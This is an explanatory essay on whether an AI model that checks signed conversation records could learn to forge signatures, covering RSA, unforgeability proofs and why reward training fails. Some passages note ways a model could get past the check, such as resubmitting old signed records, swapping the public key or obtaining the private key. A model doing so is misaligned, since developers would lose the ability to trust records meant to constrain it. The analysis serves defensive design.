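# Whether an AI that can verify digital signatures could learn to forge them

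## What do verifying and forging a signature involve?

A digital signature is a short string that the holder of a secret number, the private key, computes from a message. Anyone can check the signature with a published number, the public key. Email, electronic payments and software distribution all use signatures, because a valid one shows who produced a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since. A forgery is a signature that passes the check on a message the key holder never signed.

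Ordinary programs usually check signatures, but an AI can have reasons to do it too. Suppose a developer runs an assistant on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model doesn't remember past conversations on its own, so the developer's software shows it a record of an earlier one. Other people do get access to such material. According to the blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the interfaces that connect applications to Claude and to OpenAI's models send the application the contents of the model's hidden reasoning. Someone could edit a record so that the model acts as if it had already agreed to something, so the developer attaches a signature and has the model check it. The developer then wonders whether a model that checks thousands of signatures might learn to forge them and so produce false records that pass the check.

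### Keys, hashes and the three algorithms

*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gave definitions that cryptographers still build on. It describes a signature scheme that uses three algorithms. Key generation produces a matching private and public key. It has to use random numbers, since otherwise anyone could repeat the calculation and get the same private key. Signing takes a message and the private key and returns a signature. Verifying takes a message, a signature and the public key, and returns true or false. Verifying doesn't use the private key, which is why the developer can let a model do it.

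Most schemes sign a hash of the message, which is a fixed-length value computed from it, instead of the message itself. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the standard for US federal agencies, lists two properties that a hash function needs. It must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or to find two different inputs that produce the same hash.

The standard approves three families of scheme. RSA, named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the one with arithmetic short enough to show here. To make a toy key pair, the holder picks two primes, 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get N = 3233. She picks 17 as the public exponent. She then calculates the private exponent, 2753, which gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. Because of this, if she raises a whole number below 3233 to the power 2753, raises the result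 to the power 17, and keeps only the remainder after division by 3233 (written "mod 3233"), she gets the original number. She publishes 3233 and 17 and keeps 2753 and the two primes secret.

Say that the conversation record has the hash 2790. The holder computes 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65 and attaches 65 to the record. Whoever checks it hashes the record afresh, gets 2790, and computes 65^17 mod 3233. Squaring four times, and keeping the remainder each time, turns 65 into 992, 1232, 1547 and 789; one more multiplication by 65 gives 2790. The two numbers agree and the check passes. If someone had altered the record, its hash would almost certainly be a different number, and 65 would fail. (Real RSA signatures also pad the hash by fixed rules, which the toy leaves out.)

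Signatures made with the toy key are easy to forge. A forger who divides 3233 by the primes in order finds the factor 53 on the sixteenth try, and can then calculate the private key, 2753, from 53 and 61 just as the holder did. He may not even need the private key, because there are only 3,233 possible hashes. He could reword a false record a few thousand times until its hash happened to be 2790, then reuse the signature 65.

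Real keys are long enough to make both routes impractical. *Weak cryptography keys*, security vendor documentation from AQtive Guard, recommends an N of at least 2048 bits, and 3072 or more for long-term protection. A 2048-bit number has 617 decimal digits, and dividing it by one prime after another would take far too long. Checking a signature still takes only sixteen squarings and one multiplication with the public exponent that AQtive Guard recommends, 65537.

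A passing check proves only that the signature matches the public key in use. NIST therefore separates verification, which is the arithmetic, from validation, which also covers whether the key belongs to the supposed signer. Without validation, anyone can make a key pair, sign a false record and claim to be someone else. If the developer's software took the public key from the same untrusted file as the record, an attacker could replace both without having to forge a signature.

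### Degrees of forgery

Goldwasser and colleagues ranked the degrees to which a forger can succeed. The worst for the key's holder is key recovery, which they call a "total break", where the forger works out the private key from public information. An equivalent key works just as well. In the toy example, the exponent 413 gives exactly the same signatures as 2753.

The next most serious kind of forgery lets the forger sign any message without learning the key. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Pollard found a way to do this in a scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, using only the public key.

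The next level down is forging a signature on one particular message that the forger chose in advance. RSA without hashing or padding allows this if the holder will sign other messages on request, because multiplying the signatures on two messages gives a valid signature on the product of those messages. Suppose the forger wants a signature on 3017, which equals 1752 × 2790 mod 3233. He asks the holder to sign 1752 and 2790, receives 2 and 65, and multiplies them to get 130. This passes the check as a signature on 3017, even though the holder never saw that number.

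The weakest kind of forgery is a valid signature on a message the forger can't choose. Bare RSA can be forged this way using only the public check. The forger picks any number as the signature, say 2, and runs the public operation on it, which gives 2^17 mod 3233 = 1752. So 2 is a valid signature on 1752. A proper hash prevents this at real key sizes, because the forger would have to find a record whose hash is the number he got.

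Cryptographers expect a signature scheme to prevent even the weakest forgery, in which the forged message may be random or nonsensical. Seurin says in *Signatures* that a scheme fit for deployment must prevent this even when the attacker can get other messages signed. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that such a forgery may be only a minor nuisance, and a developer might agree, since a garbled conversation record would fool nobody.

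A model has not forged a signature, in any of these senses, if it passes on an old record with its genuine signature or persuades the key holder to sign a false record. The signature is real in both cases, though the developer may be no better off than if it had been forged.

### How a language model checks a signature

A language model could in principle do the whole check in its own text by working through the squarings as above. With the toy numbers, this is now easy for the strongest models, but it was harder for earlier ones. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of cryptographic skill, includes a small RSA problem on which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both got 44^2 mod 187 wrong. GPT-4.1 wrote 65 instead of 66, and so picked the wrong option.

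By June 2026, three models had solved every item in the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, the hardest of which was multiplying two nine-digit numbers. The page contrasts this with May 2025, when no model solved that item. I would not rely on this comparison, because the earlier run checked answers against a value that the test's software had rounded, and nobody reran the older models.

Language models still have trouble with longer numbers. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gave ten models 220 sums and products and simply asked for the exact integer. The table shows five of the models' scores on the hardest items, as correct answers out of 20.

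| Model | Products of 20-digit numbers | Sums of 300-digit numbers | Sums of 1,000-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Each model had one attempt per problem, so score differences of one or two mean little. How the models failed matters more for signatures. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong, they gave finished answers in the same form as their correct ones, with no sign of the error.

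A real signature check requires far more computation than any of these problems, because it multiplies 617-digit numbers seventeen times. By the schoolbook method, each multiplication takes about 380,000 single-digit products, compared with 400 for the largest in Mohsenvand's test. The whole check takes about 6.5 million, not counting the divisions. If errors were independent and uncorrected, a model would need to make fewer than about one per nine million products to have an even chance of finishing correctly.

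The model would also have to hash the record. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested something close to this by having gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, an old hash function. Exact tools did the arithmetic, and the model only had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four numbers from each call to the next. Of the 34 runs on the main provider that produced a hash, 21 were right. Another 71 produced none, though some of those were development runs that the researchers had cut short. Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with a second copy of the model and report that the pair could compute the hash, but they give no success rate for this. A stronger model would presumably do better, but the test inputs were at most 55 characters long and filled one block, while a record of 10,000 characters would fill 157 blocks.

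Exact arithmetic inside a network is possible but slow. Mohsenvand trained a small model to read three cells of a worksheet at a time, while ordinary code moved the view and stored the digits. Only 2,446 different views can occur, so he could test them all, and he proved that passing them guarantees correct steps at any length. Each step takes about a tenth of a second on a laptop, so computing the digit products of one real signature check one at a time would take more than a week.

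In practice, then, the model runs a standard signature program, which finishes the check in a fraction of a second and returns true or false. The arithmetic never enters the model's text. This removes a risk specific to checking in text, where the expected number is available to the model, which may write it down without calculating it. Wang and colleagues also used programs for the practical attacks in their benchmark. They set the models up as agents, which act through tools such as a command line, and let them write and run code to handle the large numbers.

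### Three meanings of "learn to forge"

The developer's worry could come true in three ways, and they have little in common.

A model might learn to forge signatures from examples. Training on many signed records would adjust the model until the strings it wrote passed the check. It could easily produce strings that look like signatures, but those would fail the check. For the toy key, a model could memorise the full list of 3,233 hashes and their signatures. With a 256-bit hash, a common length, the list would have about 10^77 entries, so the model would have to learn a rule that also works for hashes outside its training data.

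Networks can find related rules when the numbers are small. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a small network on examples of the operation that RSA uses, and it reached about 80% accuracy. It seems to have found some real structure, since its accuracy on the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped to 100% together. But no modulus was above 100, and every example included the exponent, whereas a collection of signatures does not include the private exponent.

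Alternatively, a model might work out an attack by reasoning, as a human cryptanalyst would. With the toy key, this means factoring 3233. Getting the private exponent from the factors is textbook material, and Wang and colleagues include a multiple-choice question on it. Models have had some success against less settled schemes. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found new weaknesses in Hawk, a signature scheme. An attack of this sort needs the public key and the published description of the scheme, which are available to any outsider, but it doesn't need practice at checking signatures.

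Finally, a model might obtain the key. It could find the number 2753 in its training text, in a file that someone pastes into the conversation, or by running a command on the machine where the key is stored. It could then sign with the ordinary algorithm, and no check could distinguish its signatures from the holder's. NIST's standard says that the system's security depends on keeping private keys secret, and warns that following the standard does not guarantee that a particular implementation is secure. A model may not need the key at all if it can send requests to a signing service, a program that signs what it receives without revealing the key.

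## Why does the ability to check signatures not give the ability to make them?

A model that checks signed conversation records has the public key and sees many valid signatures. Cryptographers assume that a forger has both, and they call a scheme secure only if it also withstands a forger who can choose messages and get the key holder to sign them.

### The unforgeability game

Goldwasser and colleagues gave this definition, and later writers usually present it as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the part of the key holder. The blog post *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* breaks the game into three steps:

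1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends a message and receives a valid signature on it. It can repeat this many times, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature. It wins if the signature passes the check and the message is not one that it sent in step 2.

A signature scheme has existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA) if no efficient attacker can forge a signature with more than negligible probability. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, such as the cube. A probability is negligible if, as keys get longer, it eventually falls below one over any such power. A key holder can therefore lengthen her key until forgery is impractical, while signing and checking stay fast.

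Step 2 favors the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues justify it with the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less any document a client brings. The developer's model is usually in a weaker position, because it only sees signatures on records that other people chose. In *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function*, Bellare and Micali (1990) describe the requirement that signing stay hard even for an attacker with a "teacher", and remark that this may be more than anyone needs in practice.

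Under the game's rules, a second signature on a message that the holder did sign isn't a forgery. A stronger definition, SUF-CMA, rules this out too. *Digital Signatures* (2023), a set of MIT course notes, mistakenly lists ECDSA, a common scheme based on elliptic curves, among those believed to meet the stronger definition. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, and anyone can replace one of them with its negative (modulo a public number) to get another valid signature on the same message. According to *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA*, this has led to many problems in Bitcoin. A second signature would do little harm to conversation records, unless the software used signatures to tell records apart.

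### What checking adds

The game has no step in which the attacker submits a signature and learns whether it is valid. *Digital signatures*, Boldyreva's lecture slides that reproduce part of a text by Bellare and Rogaway, explains that such a step would be pointless because the attacker has the public key and "can verify as much as it pleases". The attacker does get this step in schemes where the checker needs a secret.

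Suppose a forging program wins the game after sending a million signatures to a checking service. We can replace the service with a copy of the verification algorithm, which needs only the public key. The copy gives the same answers, so the program wins exactly as often as before, and the only extra work is a million quick calculations. But the changed program is an ordinary attacker, which can't win if the scheme is unforgeable, so the original program can't have won either.

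This covers the true-or-false verdicts that a model gets from checking. It doesn't cover the signatures on the records, which the model could not have computed alone. They are made with the private key, and in principle they could contain information that helps a forger. Step 2 addresses this, because a proof of unforgeability has to show that even signatures on messages the attacker chooses don't help.

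The public key holds enough information to forge signatures. In the toy RSA key, the numbers 3233 and 17 determine the valid signature on every hash. A forger who wants to sign the hash 2790 can run the check on 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the sixty-fifth try will pass. With a 2048-bit key there are about 2^2048 candidates, and the forger doesn't have the computing time to search them.

Training a neural network is also a computation. It starts from random weights and adjusts them by a fixed rule, using the training data. Suppose someone trains a network on a million signed records and has it write a signature for a new record. The whole procedure, including the training, is one program. If it uses only the public key and genuine signatures, it is an attacker in the game, and a proof that no efficient attacker wins applies to it just as it does to a program written by hand.

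How the training counts depends on whether it happens before or after the key is generated. If it happens before, the network's weights count as part of the attacker's program. Boldyreva's slides add the size of the attacker's code to its running time for this sort of reason, and the definition in Kalai (2025), *Lecture 9*, covers every "poly-size" attacker, however it was produced. A network that had memorised a billion private keys would still lose, because the challenger generates a new key at random in step 1.

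If the network trains on signatures made with the key under attack, the training counts as part of the attack. If the scheme has a security level of 128 bits, the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations, and a training run of 10^27 operations would fall short by a factor of about 340 billion. Training could still succeed if the network learned a much better attack than any known. Then the scheme was never unforgeable, and an ordinary program could use the same attack.

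The argument doesn't cover one case, in which the training data contains secret information. In the game, the attacker learns nothing about the private key except what the public key and the signatures reveal. A real training set might include the private key itself, or something that leads to it. For the toy key, a log file containing the number 53 would be enough, because 53 is one of the two secret primes. A network trained on that file has information that the attacker in the game lacks, so a proof of unforgeability doesn't apply to it. This advantage comes from the file, and the network would have it even if it had never checked a signature.

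### A proof with Lamport's signatures

So far, this shows only that being able to check signatures doesn't help anyone forge them if the scheme is unforgeable. To show that a scheme is unforgeable, cryptographers prove that anyone who could forge its signatures could also solve a problem believed to be infeasible. The simplest such proof is for a scheme by Leslie Lamport. In a note on his 1979 report, *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, Lamport recalls that he proposed the scheme around 1975, when Whitfield Diffie described the problem of signing documents to him. He calls it the first digital signature algorithm.

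The scheme uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If someone picks a random x and publishes f(x), no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output.

Before signing a 256-bit hash, the holder generates two random secret strings for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. These 512 strings are the private key. She applies f to each and publishes the results as the public key. To sign, she reveals the string that matches each bit of the hash. The slides in Wellesley College's *A weaker notion of security* (2016) show her signing the three-bit hash 011 by revealing the 0-string for the first bit and the 1-strings for the second and third. The checker applies f to each revealed string and compares the result with the public key. If every string is 256 bits long, the public key takes up 16 kilobytes and a signature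 takes up 8 kilobytes.

Each key can safely sign only once, so the proof uses a version of the game in which the attacker gets one signature. Suppose that a forger wins this version with probability p. The forger could be any program, including a trained network. It's then possible to build an inverter, a program that inverts f, by running the forger inside it:

1. The inverter receives a value y and has to find a string that f turns into y.
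2. It makes a Lamport key pair in the usual way, picks one of the 512 places in the public key at random, and puts y there. It knows the secret strings behind the other 511 values.
3. It gives this public key to the forger, which asks for a signature on one hash. Half the time, the signature would have to include the string behind y, and the inverter gives up. Otherwise it knows all the strings it needs and signs.
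4. The forger returns a signature on a different hash. If this signature includes a string for the place where y sits, f turns that string into y, and the inverter has what it was looking for.

The two hashes differ in at least one position. At the first such position, a successful forgery must contain a string that the inverter didn't reveal, and that string belongs to one of the 512 places in the public key. The inverter chose the place for y at random, and the forger can't tell y from the other values, because they all come from applying f to random strings. So a successful forgery has at least a 1 in 512 chance of containing a string that f maps to y, and the inverter succeeds with probability at least p/512.

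This calculation seems to ignore the runs in which the inverter stops early. MIT's notes multiply the probabilities as if the events were independent. Wellesley College's slides are more careful and imagine an inverter that has the string behind y and never stops early. The forger then receives exactly what it would in the real game, and its forgery hits y with probability at least p/512. The actual inverter behaves differently only when the requested signature would reveal the string behind y. In those runs a forgery can't count as hitting y anyway, because it would need the other string at that position, so the p/512 figure still holds.

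If a network could forge half the time, the inverter would succeed on at least one random challenge in 1,024, with little more computation than running the network takes. So if no program using a given amount of computation can invert f with probability above 2^−128, no forger using slightly less can succeed with probability above 2^−119. The argument holds regardless of how the forger works. If the network has to train on the public key first, the inverter puts y into the key and then trains the network.

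Examples do help a forger if the holder uses a Lamport key more than once. According to MIT's notes, a forger who can get the unhashed messages 000…0 and 111…1 signed obtains the entire private key. Hashing the messages first makes forgery harder, but reuse is still unsafe. After five signatures on ordinary records, typically only about 16 of the 256 positions still have a string that the holder hasn't revealed. The forger can then reword a false record until its hash needs none of the missing strings, which takes about 65,000 tries. A short program can collect the strings and run this search without any training.

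MIT's notes describe a way to sign many messages by arranging Lamport keys in a tree with 2^256 leaves. Each key above the leaves signs the two public keys below it. The holder signs each message with a randomly chosen leaf, so in practice she never uses the same leaf twice, and she creates keys only when she needs them. The scheme is secure in the full game, but each signature must include all the keys and signatures on the path to its leaf, about ten megabytes in total.

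### The paradox of 1984

Proofs of this kind once seemed self-defeating. Around 1979, Rabin proposed a scheme whose public key n is the product of two large primes. The signature on a message M is a square root of M modulo n, which anyone can check by squaring it. If M has no square root, the signer changes a few bits.

Rabin showed that forging was as hard as factoring n. Suppose n is 3233, a toy example, and we pick 10 at random. Its square is 100, which has four square roots modulo 3233: 10, 1474, 1759 and 3223. A program that takes square roots is given only the 100, so half the time it will return 1474 or 1759. If it returns 1474, then 10 + 1474 = 1484, and the largest number that divides both 1484 and 3233 is 53, one of the two prime factors of n. Finding this common divisor is easy even for very long numbers, so anyone who could forge signatures on given messages could also factor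 n.

The key holder also takes square roots when she signs. A forger can square 10, ask her to sign 100, and use her answer to factor her public key half the time. Rabin suggested adding random padding to each message before signing, so that nobody could choose the number whose root she takes. This stops the attack, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it also invalidates the proof. A forger who can sign padded messages may be unable to take the root of a given number, so his forgeries no longer provide a way to factor the key.

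It seemed that no scheme could both have a proof that forging is as hard as factoring and be safe against chosen messages. Such a proof normally contains a procedure that factors n with the help of a forger. An attacker could follow the procedure, ask the real key holder for a signature each time it called for a forgery, and end up with the factors. Williams made this argument in 1980. Goldwasser and colleagues, including Rivest, note that Williams was "misled by Rivest".

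Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest resolved the paradox in *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem* (1984). The factoring procedure in the proof can run the forger on public keys it generates, and a forger that works on a fair share of all keys will work on many of these, but the real holder signs only under her own key. In their scheme, a public key contains two products of primes and an extra random number, which the procedure has to choose in a special way. The holder fixed hers when she made the key, so an attacker can't use her signatures in place of the forgeries that the procedure needs.

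Lamport's scheme avoids the paradox in the same way. The inverter puts y into a key that it made itself. A real key holder can sign under her own key, but her signatures reveal only preimages of her own public values, which don't help to invert y.

Resolving the paradox made it possible to prove that having many genuine signatures, even on messages the forger chooses, doesn't make forging feasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a scheme that is secure if factoring is hard. Bellare and Micali then did the same using any trapdoor permutation, a function that rearranges a set of values and is hard to invert without a secret. Provably secure signatures therefore no longer depended on one problem in number theory.

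### Unhashed RSA, and why schemes hash first

The ability to check signatures gives a forger nothing beyond the public key, but in a badly designed scheme the public key may be enough to forge with. Unhashed RSA is such a scheme, because a forger can pick a signature first and then use the public key to compute the message it signs. Under the toy key, for example, the signature 2 is valid for the message 1752. Boldyreva's slides include an even simpler case, in which 1 is a valid signature on the message 1 under every RSA key.

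This forgery works even if RSA is hard to invert. The usual assumption is that RSA is hard to invert on a random number the attacker is given, but the forger in the game can choose his own message, and can do so after choosing the signature. The message will usually be meaningless, but Pointcheval and Stern (2000), in *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures*, note that such a scheme still can't certify things that look random, such as other people's keys.

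A home-made pair like this also makes it easier for the forger to sign a message he cares about. Previously, to get a signature on 3017 by multiplying, he had to ask the holder to sign both 1752 and 2790. Now that he has a signature on 1752, he can divide 3017 by 1752 modulo 3233 to get 2790, the number that gives 3017 when multiplied by 1752 modulo 3233. He then only has to ask the holder to sign 2790, which has no obvious connection to his target. If she has already signed 2790 for someone else, he doesn't have to ask her to sign anything.

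Hashing stops both tricks. A forger who picks the signature first would have to invert the hash function to find a matching record, as CS 161's online textbook *Digital Signatures* also explains. A forger who multiplies two signatures gets a valid signature on the product of two hashes, but he then has to find a record whose hash equals that product, which is infeasible with a real key and a suitable hash function.

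Kalai proves that any signature scheme that is unforgeable for short messages is also unforgeable for long ones if the signer signs a hash of each message. The hash function must be one for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. A forgery on a new message would break one of these two assumptions. If the message has the same hash as one the key holder signed, the forger has found two inputs with the same output. Otherwise, he has forged a signature on a new hash, which breaks the scheme for short messages.

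The theorem covers Lamport's scheme but not RSA, because RSA without hashing is forgeable. For RSA, cryptographers need the stronger assumption that the hash function behaves like a completely random function. Pointcheval's lecture slides give the result for full-domain hashing, in which the hashes range over all the numbers that RSA can sign. If the forger computes q hashes, his chance of success is at most q times the chance that a program with a similar running time can invert RSA on a random number. This guarantee is looser than the one for Lamport's scheme, because a forger who hashes 2^60 records weakens it by a factor of 2^60, while the factor for Lamport's scheme is fixed at 512.

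In the usual proof that hashed RSA is secure, the inverter supplies the hashes. For most messages, it picks a signature first, computes the number that this signs, and uses that number as the hash. It can then answer signing requests without the private key. For one message, picked at random, it uses the number it has to invert as the hash, and it succeeds if the forger signs that message. Picking the signature first is also the trick that breaks unhashed RSA, but a real forger can't use it against hashed RSA because he can't choose what a record hashes to.

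According to MIT's notes, no real hash function is random, since a truly random function of this kind would take infinitely many bits to write down. Pointcheval and Stern call results that assume a random hash function "arguments" for security instead of proofs. These arguments support the scheme's design, provided the hash function has no weakness of its own.

### What the proofs assume

All of these results are conditional. The proof for Lamport's scheme shows that forging is infeasible if f is one-way, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Goldwasser and Bellare (2008) therefore list "candidate" one-way functions in their lecture notes.

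Every secure signature scheme depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Proving this is an exercise in MIT's notes. The key generation step of a secure scheme is itself a one-way function. It turns random numbers into a public key, and anyone who could reverse it would get random numbers that produce a working private key. Secure signatures are therefore possible if and only if one-way functions exist.

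Signatures can be easy to check but hard to forge only if P does not equal NP, which remains an open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Forging a signature means finding a string that passes a quick check, so if P equals NP, anyone who can check signatures can also forge them. To sign a record, a forger would first ask whether it has a valid signature that begins with 0. If it does, he would ask whether one begins with 00, and otherwise whether one begins with 10, continuing one bit at a time. A "yes" can be quickly checked by looking at a valid signature with those opening bits, so if P equals NP, he could answer each question quickly. After 2,048 questions, he would have a complete 2048-bit signature. According to MIT's notes, neither one-way functions nor signature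 schemes exist if P equals NP.

Most computer scientists expect P and NP to be different, but proving it would not be enough to make signatures secure. The proof would show only that some problem in NP has no program that solves every case quickly. The hard cases might still be rare, or there might be no way to produce one together with its solution, which is what a key holder does when she makes a key pair. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require a function that is hard to invert at a random point. No function is hard to invert at every point, since a program can store the value of f(0) and return 0 when given that value.

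The early knapsack schemes show that a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases a signature scheme uses. They relied on the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. If a program could solve every case of this problem quickly, that would mean P equals NP. But the lists in the public keys were specially built so that the key's holder could solve them. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Shamir found a way to sign any message in the basic Merkle-Hellman scheme using only the public key.

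## Could a model be trained to forge by rewarding it when the check passes?

The proofs apply to trained networks as well as hand-written programs, but they assume that problems such as inverting RSA are hard. Someone might still try to train a model to forge by having it write signatures, running the check on each one, and rewarding the model whenever a signature passes. Networks have learned to forge handwritten signatures in much the same way.

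### Forging handwritten signatures

The usual tool is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator draws signatures, and the discriminator scores each drawing for how genuine it looks. Suppose a drawing scores 0.30. Because the discriminator is a network, the training program can calculate how the score would change if any pixel were slightly darker, and from that how it would change if any of the generator's weights were slightly different. The program then adjusts those weights so that a similar drawing would score perhaps 0.31. After thousands of such steps, a generator that started out drawing scribbles can produce convincing forgeries.

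Amjad, Goeller and colleagues (2024), in *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)*, report that their forgeries fooled signature-checking systems 80% to 100% of the time. Forensic examiners may be harder to fool. Marcinowski-Prażmowski (2025), in *Generative-adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures*, built a GAN that produces false signatures from a limited number of examples, then tested whether traditional handwriting examination would work on them. The examination revealed features that could lead an examiner to reject the forgeries, but most of these came from the images' poorer visual quality, which later generators could improve. According to *MSF-DiffDet*, a paper on detecting fake handwriting, the field has since moved from GANs to diffusion models, with more realistic results.

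Handwriting checks have to tolerate some variation because nobody signs exactly the same way twice. *SignatureGuard*, which describes a signature-checking network, adds that a person's style drifts over time, so any checking system has to balance accepting forgeries against rejecting genuine signatures. The system measures resemblance and accepts any signature that scores above a threshold. A forger can therefore start with a poor imitation and improve it step by step.

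### Near misses score nothing

A cryptographic check returns only true or false. Under the toy RSA key, the valid signature on the hash 2790 is 65. The check rejects 64 just as it rejects 3000, so a forger can't learn from the result that 64 was close.

A forger could try to get a graded score from the number that the check computes before it passes or fails a signature. For a valid signature, this number is 2790.

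| Candidate signature | Number computed by the check |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1577 |
| 65 | 2790 |
| 66 | 524 |
| 768 | 2791 |

The right answer is 65, but its neighbours, 64 and 66, give results far from 2790, while 768 gives a result only one away. A model rewarded for getting close to 2790 would settle on 768 and be no nearer to finding 65.

Lamport's scheme could give a forger partial credit for each correct string, because the checker tests each of the 256 revealed strings separately. A forger who copies the strings from a genuine signature on another record will typically get about half of them right. But the forger gets no partial credit within a missing string, because one with 255 of its 256 bits correct fails like any other wrong string.

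If the signature scheme is unforgeable, designing a better score won't help, because any score the forger can compute from the public key is part of the forging program.

### A training step in which every guess fails

Language models usually learn from rewards by a policy-gradient method. For a given record, the model's weights determine the probability π(s) that it will write the string s. The training program has the model write several strings s₁, …, s_N and gives each a reward R, here 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. It then changes the weights by

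step size × (1/N) × [R₁ ∇log π(s₁) + … + R_N ∇log π(s_N)].

Moving the weights in the direction ∇log π(s) makes the string s more likely, so strings that earn a reward become more likely.

Suppose the model tries to sign the hash 2790 and writes 12, 64, 900 and 3001. All four fail, so every reward R is zero, the sum is zero and the weights don't change. Many versions of the method first subtract the batch's average reward from each reward, but here the average is also zero, so the result is the same.

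Punishing failures doesn't help either. If every failed string scores −1, subtracting the average score again leaves zero. Without the subtraction, each update makes the strings the model just tried slightly less likely. But the probabilities of all the strings must add up to 1, so when every string gets the same reward, the updates cancel out on average and the model drifts at random.

With the toy key, training would eventually teach the model some signatures. A blind guess passes once in 3,233 tries on average. When the model guesses 65 for the hash 2790, the check passes, and the update makes the model more likely to give 65 for that hash again. This teaches the model only one signature and doesn't help with the hash 2791, whose signature is 768, but the model could learn the rest in the same way.

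With a real key, the model would in practice never produce a first success to reward. A blind guess at a 2048-bit RSA signature has a chance of about 2^−2048. Suppose the model somehow does far better, so that each try succeeds with probability 2^−128, and that it makes 10^12 tries per second, far more than any language model could write. In a year it would make about 3.2 × 10^19 tries, or 2^65, and the chance that even one of them passes would be about 2^65 × 2^−128 = 2^−63, or 10^−19. The model would need about seven billion billion years to have an even chance of a single success.

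Training could still reinforce ways to pass the check without forging anything, such as resubmitting an old signed record or replacing the public key.

### Learning from correct examples

Training on examples avoids the problem of the missing first success, since the trainer can give the model correct answers from the start. For unhashed RSA, the trainer can make the examples without the key holder's help by picking signatures and running the public check to get the numbers they sign. The trainer can generate millions of these pairs by computer, then try to train a network to produce the signature from the number.

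Kearns and Valiant studied this kind of problem in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). If an efficient learning method could use message-signature pairs to predict even the last bit of a signature noticeably better than chance, an attacker could make his own pairs, run the method on them and use the result to invert RSA. So if inverting RSA is infeasible, no efficient method can learn to predict even that bit, whatever kind of network it trains. A network of moderate size could compute the signature with the private exponent built in, but it would be hard to find that network from the examples.

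A more general result comes from pseudorandom functions, which use a short secret key and produce outputs that no efficient program without the key can distinguish from random ones. If a network could learn to predict the output for a new input, it could be used to tell the function from a random one, whose outputs nobody can predict. No efficient learner can therefore learn such a function, even if it chooses the inputs. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, so this result doesn't depend on RSA.

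Even quite simple functions can be hard to learn. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that some networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn from examples, under the related assumption that certain outputs look random to any efficient program.

The argument about pseudorandom functions doesn't apply directly to signatures, which aren't pseudorandom. Anyone with the public key can tell a valid signature from a random string by checking it. The corresponding guarantee for signatures is unforgeability.

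### Where gradient training fails

Other results don't assume that any problem is hard, but they cover only learning by following the gradient, the usual way to train networks. The gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the error fastest. If it is almost the same whatever the secret is, following it can't reveal the secret.

*Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev et al., 2023) proves a result of this kind for the discrete logarithm, the problem behind ECDSA. The discrete logarithm of x is the number of times a base element has to be combined with itself to give x. If combining means addition modulo 11 and the base is 2, the logarithm of 3 is 7, because seven twos make 14, which leaves 3 when divided by 11. An ECDSA private key is a logarithm like this, but with points on an elliptic curve in place of small numbers.

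They considered a network that only has to learn whether the logarithm is odd or even. For a group with p elements, where p is prime, they showed that the variance of the gradient across different bases is at most a constant times ln p/√p, times a factor that depends on the network. This bound holds for networks of any size. For a 256-bit p, ln p/√p is about 5 × 10^−37. In practice, rounding errors and the random choice of examples would hide a signal that small.

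The theorem doesn't show that ECDSA is secure, for two reasons. First, its bound is an average over random bases, while the elliptic-curve standards fix one base for everyone, so in principle a network might do unusually well on that base. More importantly, the theorem describes a weakness of the training method, and it applies even where the problem is easy. For addition modulo p, Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors finds the logarithm in a fraction of a second. Yet when Takhanov and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer on this version, its success rate still fell as the numbers got longer.

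Researchers have found the same weakness with parities. A parity function reports whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd. Simple algebra can find those positions from a modest number of examples. But Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with slight random disturbances fails to train networks with one hidden layer on any single parity above a certain size. Such results depend on the training setup. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), training on small batches can learn parities in a reasonable time if the starting weights are chosen carefully enough. I therefore think the gradient results explain well why ordinary training fails, but they don't guarantee that all training will.

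### Networks trained against ciphers

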